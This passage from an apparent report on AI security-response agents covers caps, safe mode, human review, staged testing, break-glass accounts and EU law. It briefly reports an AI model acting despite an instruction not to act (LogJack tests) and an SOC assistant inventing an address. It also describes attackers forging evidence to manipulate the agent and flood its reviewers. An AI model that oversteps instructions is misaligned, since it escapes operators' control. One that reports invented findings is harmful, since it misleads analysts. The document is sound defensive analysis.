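However, separate caps allow more suspensions in total. Suppose the example company has ten departments of 200 people, each with a cap of five suspensions a day. The agent would exceed one of these caps by chance only about once in 68 years, but an attacker who spreads the forgeries evenly could get 50 people suspended in a day instead of 12. Adding an overall cap of 12 would limit the harm again, but it would also bring back the single target. The company could set the overall cap at about 20, but an attacker willing to forge more evidence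 could still reach it.

#### Priority for strong evidence

The most useful protection is a separate allowance for suspensions based on evidence that only someone in control of the account could have produced. Attackers can't use up this allowance with forged evidence, so the agent can still suspend a hijacked account after entering safe mode.

In the earlier example, an attacker's forgeries raise the number of flags from about four a day to 24. If the agent suspends the flagged accounts in random order and stops at 12, about 11 of the 12 are innocent, and half of the compromised accounts stay open until a person decides. With a separate allowance for cases with strong evidence, the agent can suspend every compromised account that leaves such evidence, however many forgeries came first.

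This allowance also needs a limit, because evidence that outsiders can't forge may still be wrong, as Microsoft's false alerts about leaked credentials were in 2025. Eight suspensions a day would be enough for the example company, which has an average of 1.8 compromised accounts a day and would exceed eight by chance about once in 25 years. Together with the cap of 12, this limit allows at most 20 suspensions a day, or 1% of accounts.

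An attacker who controls many accounts can still use up the reserved allowance by misusing some of them openly. The attacker loses at least eight working accounts to protect one, which might be worthwhile if that one belongs to an administrator. The agent can still end the administrator's sessions and require a second factor, since safe mode permits both. This won't stop an attacker who has also registered their own second factor, so a person should receive alerts about administrator accounts before any others.

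## Handing decisions to a person who can answer in time

Confidence thresholds, action caps and safe mode all send some decisions to a person. This protects users only if the person answers correctly before the attack is over. An organisation therefore needs to know how fast and accurate its reviewers are, and how many cases they can handle.

ISACA, an association of IT auditors, reports in *RSA 2026* that 56% of respondents to its poll could not say how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident. SecODD's intervention probability would give organisations a figure for speed, but it doesn't measure whether people make the right decision.

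### How fast and accurate reviewers are

Estimates of how long it takes to review an alert vary widely. In *‘Give Me Structure’*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) expected junior analysts at a commercial SOC to need about ten minutes. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* gives an average of 75 minutes, from a survey of 250 professionals. According to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026), the average organisation in another survey receives 4,330 alerts a day, and its seven staff investigate 37% of them. Each person therefore investigates about 229 alerts a day, which leaves about two minutes for each in an eight-hour day.

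Companies that sell AI for SOCs paid for both surveys, and the respondents probably defined "investigation" differently, so an organisation should time its own reviewers. The example company's reviewers take ten minutes.

*SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of incident-response agents, estimates that experienced analysts under time pressure recognise 85% to 90% of attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms. It cites general operational data for these figures and did not test analysts itself. If these figures are right, a reviewer would approve 20% to 30% of wrongful suspensions.

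More human review can also lead to more missed attacks. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) modelled a system that sends alerts to analysts who are right 90% of the time. When the analysts had time to review every alert instead of about one in eight, the false-alarm rate fell from 12.6% to 0.7%. But the share of attacks detected also fell, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analysts dismissed some real ones.

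### Flooding the reviewers

When an attacker forges evidence against 20 of the example company's accounts, the detector flags about 24. One reviewer needs four hours to review them. If all 2,000 accounts are flagged, the reviews take 333 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work. An attacker can therefore use forged evidence to overload the reviewers as well as to lock out users.

Four hours is too long for most of the 24 cases. At the $500 a minute assumed earlier, an intruder does $50,000 of damage in 100 minutes, the same as if nobody had noticed the attack. By then the reviewer will have answered only ten cases. Answering all 24 within half an hour would take eight reviewers.

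An attacker can cause long delays without exceeding the reviewer's capacity of six cases an hour. If cases arrive at random and each takes ten minutes, the average wait before a review starts is

wait = 5 minutes × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that is taken up. With three cases an hour, u is 50% and the wait is five minutes. With five an hour it is 25 minutes, and with 5.7 an hour it is 95 minutes. At seven an hour, the queue grows by one case every hour until the attacker stops or more reviewers arrive.

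Huang and Zhu named this kind of attack in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (2021). The attacker sends many harmless feints that set off alerts, so that operators miss the real attack among them. *RADAMS* (2021) gives the example of an attacker who repeatedly enters wrong passwords for a database while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. Huang and Zhu propose software that makes some alerts less noticeable so that operators can finish the one they are working on. It learns which alerts to play down from the results of earlier inspections. In simulations, it reduced the risk by up to 20%.

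Reducing the number of separate decisions helps more. If 20 flags rest on entries in the same log, the reviewer can first check whether an outsider could have written those entries, which might settle all 20 in ten minutes. But dismissing the flags together could also clear an account that an intruder controls, so the agent should keep watching these accounts and move to the front of the queue any case with evidence that outsiders can't produce.

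The company can also reserve part of its reviewers' time for other kinds of evidence, so a flood of failed logins can't take up all their time.

### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who gets only an account name and a score has to either repeat the agent's investigation or trust its result. Kang and colleagues propose showing the reviewer the possible actions, the assets affected, how uncertain the agent is, the consequences, and whether staff can reverse the action. The table shows what a request from the example company's agent might contain.

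| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Suspend the payroll manager's account |
| Evidence and its origin | 40 failed logins, recorded by the login service (anyone who knows the username could cause them); a support ticket about strange emails (anyone could have sent it) |
| What the agent could not check | Whether the mailbox has new forwarding rules, because the mail log stopped arriving at 01:40 |
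| Who would be affected | The payroll manager, and all 2,000 employees if the account is still suspended on Friday, when salaries are due |
| How to undo it | The help desk can restore the account in six minutes |
| If nobody answers within ten minutes | Keep requiring a second factor for two hours and alert the SOC supervisor |

The origin of the evidence matters because an agent can mistake background information for a finding. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a working SOC that called a ticket malicious after a Windows machine had contacted a harmless website. The alert included a link to known malware, but only as documentation, and nothing connected that malware to the machine. On another ticket, the assistant listed a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor its search results. A PocketAgents-style check against the telemetry would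 catch the invented address.

In *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, a Russian article on how much autonomy to give AI investigators, Antipov (2026) warns against treating a missing record as proof of safety. If the network log never arrived, the agent can't determine whether a suspicious program contacted an outside server. Antipov wants the agent to hand over the sequence of events, the original records and a list of what it could not establish.

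The agent should also ask about a specific action, because "Should we suspend this account?" is a clearer question than "Is this malicious?" The SOC's analysts and its assistant disagreed outright on seven tickets, which the assistant had called malicious and the analysts closed as benign. Only one was a clear error by the assistant. Analysts also closed tickets as benign because the network had already dropped the traffic, so they and the assistant could agree on the facts and still choose different labels.

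Some evidence suggests that a fixed structure improves reviews. Kersten and colleagues had five junior analysts work through four stages: whether the alert is relevant, what other alerts surround it, what is known about the machine, and whether the attack succeeded. Five others worked as usual. On alerts that deserved escalation, the structured group was correct in 39 of 44 assessments (89%) and the other group in 29 of 44 (66%). On the remaining alerts, both groups were correct in about 95% of assessments. The researchers did not assign the analysts at random, and the structured group had extra training, so the structure may not account for the whole difference.

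### When nobody answers

If nobody answers in time, the agent can carry out the action, do nothing, or apply a short, reversible restriction. The table compares these defaults for an account with a 10% chance of being compromised. It uses the example company's costs and assumes that requiring a second factor stops four out of five intruders.

| Default | Cost if there is an attack | Cost if there is none | Expected cost | How an attacker could exploit it |
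|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the account | $0 | $2,000 | $1,800 | Flood the reviewers so that forged cases go through unreviewed |
| Do nothing | $50,000 | $0 | $5,000 | Flood the reviewers and keep using a stolen account |
| Require a second factor | $10,000 | $5 | $1,005 | Register a second factor on the stolen account in advance |

Suspending the account has a lower expected cost than requiring a second factor when the probability is above about 17%. At night the agent asks a person only about cases below 9%, so requiring a second factor is always the better default. During the day it asks about cases up to 28%, and for those above 17% suspension would have a slightly lower expected cost.

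But suspending accounts by default would defeat the purpose of asking a reviewer, because an attacker could get an account suspended without approval by keeping the reviewers busy for ten minutes. The company should therefore use the restriction during the day too, and bring in a second reviewer for the stronger cases.

The agent needs no approval to require a second factor, so it can do that when it sends the request. This also limits the damage during the review. If nobody answers, the restriction stays in place a little longer.

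Other actions need their own milder substitutes, such as blocking a few ports on a domain controller instead of isolating it. For accounts, Kang and colleagues also suggest a "selective hold", which could mean delaying large payments from an account while its owner keeps working.

A restriction that renews indefinitely locks out anyone who can't meet its requirements, such as an employee who has lost a phone. The example company's restriction lasts two hours, and the agent may renew it once. After that, the SOC supervisor has to decide. The company should also count unanswered requests, because a rising number means it has too few reviewers or somebody is flooding them.

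### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention and accuracy that many false alarms are thought to cause. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested this with 52 volunteers at a US university, many of them students. The volunteers judged alarms about users who had logged in from two distant cities within an implausibly short time. In one group, 50% of the alarms were false, compared with 86% in the other.

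The typical participant in each group recognised about 85% of the real attacks. The group with more false alarms took 40% longer. Its median precision, the share of escalated alarms that were real, was 33%, compared with 80% in the other group.

Most of the fall in precision would have happened even with equally good judgement, because a larger share of the other group's alarms was false. The 50% group wrongly escalated roughly a fifth of its false alarms. At the same rate, the other group would have escalated about nine false alarms and six real ones, for a precision of 40%. Only the remaining drop from 40% to 33% suggests worse judgement, and both groups classified about three-quarters of all alarms correctly. The task also lasted less than an hour, too short to show how months of false alarms affect an analyst.

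The slowdown matters more for the example company. Its flags are about 50% false on an ordinary day and 92% false when an attacker forges evidence against 20 accounts. If its reviewers also slow down by 40%, reviewing the 24 cases takes more than five and a half hours instead of four.

### The claim that analysts missed three times as many attacks

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Antipov's article, published in October 2026, reports that analysts who were told by an AI that something was safe missed three times as many attacks as those who worked without the AI. The figure probably comes from a Microsoft trial described in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which found a 2.7-fold difference.

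Bono gave 167 professional security analysts 25 emails each, drawn from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, and asked them to decide which were malicious. One group of 56 analysts saw the verdicts and reasons of Microsoft's phishing agent, with the emails it had flagged as malicious at the top of the queue. A control group of 52 worked without the agent and saw the emails in random order. A third group saw the emails in the agent's order but without its verdicts, and didn't know that an AI was involved. Bono paid the analysts more for working quickly and accurately.

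The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted errors to see how analysts would react. Each queue contained one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of the "malicious" verdicts and 95% of the "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analyst's mistake | With the agent | Control group |
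|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct verdict | Called it harmless | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious, false verdict | Called it harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, correct verdict | Called it malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, false verdict | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |

The claim apparently comes from the second row. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the comparison is between about 26 misses in one group and nine in the other. The difference is statistically significant, but some of it may come from the order of the emails, because analysts with the agent always saw this email after the ones the agent had called malicious.

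In this trial, the agent hardly changed how many attacks the analysts missed, but it did change which ones. They missed more only where the agent had wrongly called an email safe. Each queue had five malicious emails, and the agent's verdict was correct for four of them. On average, the analysts missed 0.94 of the five with the agent and 0.89 without it.

The last row matters most for wrongful containment. Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, because the small difference from the control group could be due to chance. But analysts still agreed with the false verdict 54% of the time. If each agreement had approved a suspension, more than half of the wrongful suspensions would have gone ahead. These harmless emails seem to have looked unusually suspicious, since the control group also misjudged almost half of them. An attacker trying to get a legitimate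 user suspended would also choose evidence that looks unusually suspicious.

Studies in other fields suggest that the bias is stronger when overruling the AI takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checking an AI's labels corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. Refusing a request should therefore take no more clicks or typing than approving it.

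Training and a stake in the result may help people resist wrong AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that US military cadets followed such advice on easy identification tasks 8.3% of the time, against 18.2% for the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias in studies where experts did their usual work. But the agent's false reassurance misled many of Bono's analysts, who were professionals doing a familiar kind of task.

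### Whether human approval is worth having

Some security leaders want to stop asking people to approve individual actions. One reason is speed. Francis deSousa, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, calls a human in the loop "just too slow when you have an agentic attack" (quoted in Witts, *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try*, 2026). Another is the number of agents, which is expected to reach the thousands in large companies, according to TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026).

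The more serious objection is that approval becomes a formality. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, argues that automation bias cancels out the intended oversight, and that a strategy has already failed if it depends on someone spotting a tiny deviation in a 10,000-line log. It recommends that people audit the agent's rules and limits instead of its individual actions. Bono similarly recommends letting the agent close, without review, emails it labels harmless, because analysts mostly agree with it anyway. That saves a lot of time, but an attacker who deceives the agent then faces no human check.

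Others want to keep human approval for the most serious actions. Speakers at the Black Hat security conference in August called for human oversight of high-risk actions, according to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026). Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed also insisted on a human in the loop, although they worried more about relying too much on language models than about the models making things up. In a survey of 536 professionals reported in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), 63% had seen significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats. Respondents were comfortable with AI classifying threats but much less comfortable with it confirming that an attack was real.

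These are mostly opinions, and there is little direct evidence on whether reviewers catch an agent's mistakes. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible AI in its field. It cites a study with a sample of only ten, in which experts accepted fake threat reports as genuine as often as authentic ones. AIOpsDoom's planted fixes were plausible enough that reviewers might accept them too. But the SOC analysts who overruled their AI assistant caught a real error.

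Even a mediocre reviewer is worth having if a mistake would be expensive enough. Suppose half of an agent's requests are wrong, and reviewers refuse 46% of the wrong ones, as in Bono's trial. A wrong suspension costs $2,000, so reviewing suspensions saves an average of $460 each. But each review costs $50 plus an average of $2,500 in damage during the delay, so the agent should act alone. A wrong mass revocation costs $4 million, so review saves an average of $920,000. The net benefit is smaller, because reviewers will also delay or refuse some justified revocations, but a ten-minute check still costs much less than it saves.

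Critics of routine approval are therefore right that an agent shouldn't need it to suspend one ordinary account, because enforced limits protect users better than a tired reviewer does. Approval makes more sense for the few actions that could stop the whole company, provided that the reviewer has time and can see where the evidence came from. The limits must still apply to those actions, because forged evidence that fools the agent may also fool the reviewer.

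An organisation can tell whether approval has become a formality by measuring the share of unjustified requests that reviewers refuse. It can't tell from the overall approval rate. If 95% of an agent's requests are justified, a careful reviewer will approve about 95% of all requests, only slightly fewer than a reviewer who approves everything.

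## Testing the settings and restoring access after a mistake

The thresholds, caps and review times chosen for a response agent are estimates, and some will be wrong. An organisation can find many errors by running the agent on past incidents, then running it alongside human analysts without letting it act, then letting it act on a small group of users. It should also rehearse, in an isolated copy of its systems, an attack that tricks the agent into locking out legitimate users. Some errors will still get through, so staff need a practised way to restore access.

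### Replaying past incidents

In a replay, the agent reads stored telemetry from a period that investigators have already examined. Ninety days of the example company's records contain about 360 flags, roughly half of them on innocent accounts. The results show how often the agent would have suspended the wrong person and whether it would have exceeded its caps. The records should include unusual but harmless days, such as a data migration or the arrival of 200 new laptops.

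The agent must see each record only when it would have arrived. An old support ticket may end with the investigator's verdict, and an agent that reads the verdict too early will look better than it is. The replay also stops being realistic once the agent acts. If the agent would have suspended a hijacked account at 10:00, the intruder's activity at 10:05 would not have happened. Testers should therefore score only the first containment decision in each incident.

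Records of past incidents include only attacks that somebody noticed. A simulation such as OpenSec can add attacks the company has never experienced. Testers can also insert forged records into the telemetry from those incidents and count how many innocent accounts the agent would suspend because of them.

### Running the agent without authority

Next, the agent reads live telemetry and records what it would do, while analysts handle the same cases as usual. The analysts shouldn't see its verdicts until they have given their own, because false reassurance from an AI misled many of the professionals in Bono's phishing trial. Another person can settle disagreements between the agent and the analysts. At four flagged cases a day, the company needs 75 days to collect 300.

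The agent's login should not have permission to contain anything during this period. An instruction not to act is a weaker safeguard because a model may act anyway, as Llama 3.3 70B sometimes did in Shah's LogJack tests.

This test also lets the company compare the agent's mistakes with its analysts' mistakes. If analysts alone would wrongly suspend three people a day, an agent that wrongly suspends two is an improvement. But because the agent can't suspend accounts during the test, the test can't show whether a suspension would stop the payroll program or whether the help desk could undo it.

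### Releasing it to a small group

The company can then let the agent act on perhaps 100 accounts, later on 500, and finally on all 2,000. The first group should include people from every department. IT staff often volunteer for trials, but their logins are unusual. If the group included the whole help desk, the agent could also mistakenly block everyone who restores access.

A group of 100 accounts would have only one wrongful suspension every ten days on average, so it gives a poor estimate of the error rate. It is more useful for finding faults that affect many accounts, though it can still miss them. Suppose a fault affects 20 of the 2,000 accounts, all used on the same old phone model. A random group of 100 has a 36% chance of including none of them, compared with 4% for a group of 300.

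Each new detection rule, model version or set of instructions should start with the small group again. This is hard to keep up when a fix is urgent. In November, Forlini (2026) reported in *A failure of implementation* that IT teams were rushing to patch flaws AI had uncovered, and that some patches were causing system failures. For an urgent new rule, the company can let the agent raise alerts on every account immediately but contain only accounts in the small group.

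### The CrowdStrike outage

The largest recent failure of security software shows what can happen without a staged release. CrowdStrike's Falcon runs deep inside Windows on customers' machines. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Falcon a faulty update, meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, that made Windows crash. Neither an attack nor automatic containment by Falcon caused the crash.

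CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total.

Withdrawing the update protected machines that came online later but did not repair the ones that had crashed. Somebody needed direct access to each affected computer to repair it (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025, *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*). CrowdStrike counted about 99% of its Windows installations back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

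Tully and colleagues used internet scans to detect disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals (34%). Of the 1,098 services they examined, 239, including health records and fetal monitoring, dealt directly with patients. The scans can't confirm what staff experienced, since a hospital may have had a workaround. According to TechInformed, Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 7,000 flights over five days and sued CrowdStrike for $500 million.

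CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update format that had 21 fields when Falcon supplied only 20 values. In every test and in the first four releases that used this format, the 21st field accepted any value, so Falcon did not try to read the missing one. The July update required a specific value in that field, which made Falcon read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

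CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution covered this kind of content update. A company that releases its response agent in stages should therefore check whether detection rules, lists of suspicious addresses or the language model can change without going through those stages.

After a faulty content update crashed 8.5 million machines, CrowdStrike began sending updates to a small test group first and then to successively larger groups, with a waiting period before each step. If it had started with 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed. Customers can now set different schedules for test systems, workstations and critical machines, or stay on a particular content version.

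CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes two recovery tools. One detects when a machine keeps crashing and moves it into a restricted mode without human help. The other is a toolkit for repairing machines that can't be reached in the usual way. The article gives no recovery times, so customers should test both on their own machines.

### Rehearsing a provoked lockout

A rehearsal tests the agent and the staff together. The company builds a copy of its login service, response agent and help desk tools, with invented users. The copy must have its own credentials and no connection to the live systems, or a test could suspend a real employee's account.

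Testers who know what triggers the agent then try to get innocent users suspended. Their targets should include administrators and help desk staff, and they should also try to push the agent into safe mode while a simulated intruder uses another account. The staff have to notice the problem, stop the agent and restore everyone's access without using any account it has suspended. At least one rehearsal should take place at night.

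A copy with 200 accounts understates how long recovery would take. The help desk can restore those accounts in four hours, but it would need 40 hours to restore all the accounts at the real company. The rehearsal should therefore also time a method that restores many accounts at once.

### Four measures

| Measure | How to count it | Example company |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful blocks per thousand users | Innocent people who lost access, divided by thousands of users | 1 a day, or about 30 a month |
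| Time to restore access | From the moment a person loses access until that person can work again | 6 minutes of help desk time, plus the wait |
| Share of actions successfully reversed | Reversals that fully restored access within the planned time, divided by all attempted reversals | Unknown until tested |
| Missed attacks | Attacks that the agent neither contained nor passed to a person, divided by all known attacks | 10% |

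The company needs all four, because an agent that never acts would have no wrongful blocks and nothing to reverse. It should also report the slowest recoveries as well as the typical one. Tully and colleagues used address scans to time the recovery of hospital services in the CrowdStrike outage. Of the services they timed, 58% were back within six hours, but 8% were down for more than 48 hours.

Missed attacks are the hardest to count. The example company's agent misses one compromised account every five days, so a check of 100 random unflagged accounts on a given day would have only about a 1% chance of finding a compromised one. Testers can stage attacks on test accounts instead. If they stage 50 and the agent misses five, its true miss rate is probably between 3% and 22%.

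### How many trials are enough

A test without errors does not prove that errors are impossible. If each trial has the same chance p of an error and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without any error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent makes no errors in 300 trials, the upper limit on its error rate is 0.99% at 95% confidence. An agent with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit, 1%.

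| Upper limit on the error rate | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 | about 90 |
| 1% | about 300 | about 470 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 |

The example company could use this to test reversals. Suspending and restoring 300 test accounts takes 30 hours of help desk time, or six hours each for five people. If all 300 test reversals work, the failure rate for real ones should be at most about 1%. With about 730 wrongful suspensions a year, up to seven people a year might still be unable to get back in by the normal route. Lowering the limit on the failure rate to 0.1% would take 300 hours of testing.

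The trials must also be independent and resemble the real cases. Restoring 300 ordinary accounts in one afternoon is weak evidence of how well restoration would work for administrators' accounts or on a day when the directory is overloaded. CrowdStrike's review says that the company relied partly on four earlier successful releases. Four successes, even in independent trials, would rule out only failure rates above 53%. None of these releases used the 21st field, so even a thousand more like them would not have revealed the fault.

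The calculation doesn't cover an attacker who adapts. Suppose 1% of possible false records get an innocent user suspended. An attacker who tries different records will find one that works after about 100 attempts on average, and can then reuse it. The agent may wrongly suspend a user almost every time that record appears, even though it passed a test on ordinary cases. The company learns more about provoked lockouts by measuring how quickly skilled testers can cause them and how many people lose access before a cap stops the agent.

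### Recent mistakes by security products

Faulty detection rules regularly block legitimate things without an attacker's involvement. Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026), a service notice, describes how an updated rule for spotting malicious web addresses quarantined legitimate email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service, from 5 to 12 February. Microsoft then delivered the quarantined messages, but a reply to a customer who needed an answer that week would still have been too late. A company that counts such cases as successful reversals will overstate how well its recovery works.

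On 30 April, a Microsoft Defender update began flagging genuine DigiCert root certificates as malware. Windows uses these certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, reports that Defender removed some of them from customers' machines. Microsoft had written the detection rule quickly to protect customers after attackers misused other DigiCert certificates, and made it too broad.

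According to Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, updating Defender should restore the missing certificates automatically. But some organisations had already taken the alerts for a real infection and rebuilt entire systems. These rebuilds did more damage than the original mistake, and a prompt explanation might have prevented them.

WinFuture's *Safe Link spinnt* (2026) reports a similar error in September, when the part of Defender that checks links marked ordinary Google links as malware. None of these reports gives the number of affected users, so they show that such mistakes recur but not how common they are.

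### Expiring blocks and tested reversal

Automatic expiry limits the harm from a mistaken block that nobody notices. Without it, the example company loses about 40,000 hours of working time when all 2,000 employees are locked out. If each suspension ends after four hours, the help desk restores 200 people before then and the other 1,800 regain access together. The loss falls to about 7,600 hours.

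The login service should run the timer, so that blocks still expire if the agent crashes or staff switch it off. However, an intruder can also wait for a suspension to expire. The company can reduce that risk by requiring a second factor when the suspension ends. If only someone in control of the account could have produced the evidence, the suspension should last until a person has reviewed it.

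For the remaining cases, staff need a reversal procedure they have already tested. The agent's software should save settings before changing them, because re-enabling an account may not restore its group memberships or scheduled jobs. Staff should stop the agent and withdraw the faulty rule before restoring anyone's access, or the agent may suspend the same people again. They should restore administrators and the help desk first, then people with urgent work. The agent gets its authority back only under the rules for leaving safe mode.

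Some users can restore their own access by resetting their password, as an Office 365 for IT Pros writer did in April 2025. This saves the help desk a lot of work, but only if the agent hasn't blocked password resets too.

### Break-glass accounts

If the agent has suspended every administrator, somebody has to use a break-glass account. An organisation can also lock itself out without a response agent. Microsoft describes a set-up in which every administrator needs approval to use administrative powers, and only administrators whose powers are already active can give it. If no administrator's powers are active, nobody can approve a request.

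Microsoft recommends at least two such accounts in Entra ID, with these precautions:

- The accounts exist only in the cloud and don't depend on the company's own login servers.
- Their administrator role is permanently active, and no access rule can block them.
- They use a different login method from other administrators, such as a physical security key if the others use a phone app.
- Staff keep the keys in fireproof safes at separate locations.
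- Every login alerts other administrators, and a team reviews it afterwards.

The response agent should have no permission to disable these accounts. Listing them as exempt is less reliable, because a faulty update could change or bypass the list.

A powerful account that no rule can block is very attractive to an attacker. Older advice exempted it from needing a second factor, but Practical 365 explains that Microsoft no longer allows this. A stolen password is now much less useful, but staff also need the security key and have to be able to reach it at any hour.

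An attacker might also provoke a lockout to make administrators use the emergency account on a machine the attacker already controls. Microsoft's requirement to use a designated secure workstation helps prevent this. The company should also exclude that workstation from the agent's control, or the agent might isolate it during the emergency.

Break-glass accounts can also fail through neglect. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that an organisation may discover during a crisis that the credentials have expired, or that the accounts or alerts no longer work. Staff should test the accounts at least every 90 days and whenever someone leaves the IT team. The same guidance recommends changing the credentials every 90 days, while Microsoft's main instructions say that they must not expire. Staff can follow both by changing the credentials during the test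 and keeping automatic expiry turned off.

A test should include a real administrative task, such as restoring a suspended test user, because an account that can log in may still lack the necessary permissions. If the login method uses a device, Microsoft also recommends that the device work over two independent network connections, such as the office network and a mobile one.

### Communicating during a lockout

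People who have lost their accounts can't read an email about it, and an outage can disrupt several tools at once. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), a Windows defect on 12 November 2026 disrupted email, the chat service Teams, Defender and Intune, which companies use to manage their machines. A company that planned to announce a lockout in Teams and repair machines through Intune could have lost both.

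The example company therefore needs a channel with separate logins, such as a phone line with a recorded message or a chat service from another provider. Staff should have the contact details on paper and practise using them during the rehearsal. The channel must also carry the agent's urgent alerts and alerts about break-glass logins, because the people who receive them may have lost access to their usual accounts.

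A supplier's status page can also help, but it may lag behind events. During the Entra ID lockouts, Office 365 for IT Pros reported finding nothing about the problem on Microsoft's service health page, while other customers received an explanation from Microsoft's support staff. An organisation can save time by checking its agent's record of actions, which should show whether the agent suspended the accounts.

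Attackers take advantage of confusion about outages. *High volume phishing campaign uses Microsoft 365 outage lures* (Jasmin, Armer and Kale, 2026) describes a large campaign in November that targeted organisations in many sectors with messages about a Microsoft 365 outage. The company's recovery messages should therefore not ask anyone to follow a link and log in. They can tell employees that the company's own defences caused the lockout, which number to call and when to expect more news.

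An attacker who caused the lockout can also call the help desk and pretend to be a locked-out employee. To guard against this, the help desk can call employees back on a number the company already had on file, and check the identity of administrators in person or by video. These checks take time, so the company should include them when it measures recovery time.

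## Legal duties and responsibility for a wrongful lockout

The main AI and cybersecurity laws in the EU, the United States and South Korea generally let security software block users without human approval. EU law makes a clear exception for people who work through online platforms. After a wrongful lockout, an organisation may still have to report the incident, show that it had prepared for it, and compensate anyone harmed.

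### Whether a response agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties, including human oversight, for high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, an explanatory passage of the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from this category.

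The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this exclusion to a decoy system that neutralises cyber threats in real time. A security tool therefore doesn't become high-risk just because it acts on its own. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* also excludes a tool that looks for intruders on an electricity grid's communication network, but this one only alerts staff and runs separately from the systems that control the grid.

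Neither example settles whether the exclusion covers an agent that can cut off the computers controlling a grid or a water pump. Its purpose is still cybersecurity, but a false positive could have physical effects. If the agent also shut down faulty equipment to prevent accidents, it would probably lose the exclusion. Even then, it would be high-risk in this category only if its user were an organisation that a member state had formally identified as critical. Hospitals are not a listed sector.

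AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, if the product needs an independent assessment before sale. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, a safety component is one intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or one whose failure endangers people or property. The European Commission gives the example of software that times a lift's doors for efficiency but could injure someone if it malfunctioned.

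By the same reasoning, security software built into a patient monitor could be high-risk if a false positive would stop the monitor. A separate agent protecting the hospital's network probably would not be, because it is not part of the monitor. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reports a preliminary interpretation that treated AI security components in internet-connected devices as high-risk. Vendors of such devices should check whether that interpretation fits the amended definition.

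A third category covers AI that manages workers. The European Commission's *Employment* includes the example of a tutoring platform that automatically suspends teachers with low performance scores. An agent that suspends a hijacked account is unlikely to fall into this category, because it judges whether an intruder is using the account. A tool that scores employees' behaviour to find disloyal staff and then removes their access is more likely to, but none of the Commission's examples covers security monitoring.

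These interpretations could change. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), the guidelines will remain non-binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

The high-risk duties have not started. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July changes moved the date for the listed uses, such as infrastructure and employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for regulated products to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, which might happen when a vendor replaces an agent's language model. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) adds that high-risk systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

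Every organisation that uses AI must take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who operate it, whatever the system's risk category. The organisation doesn't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### What Article 14 would require

If a response agent were high-risk, Article 14 of the Act would require its supplier to design it for human oversight. The people overseeing it would need to be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state (European Commission, *Article 14*).

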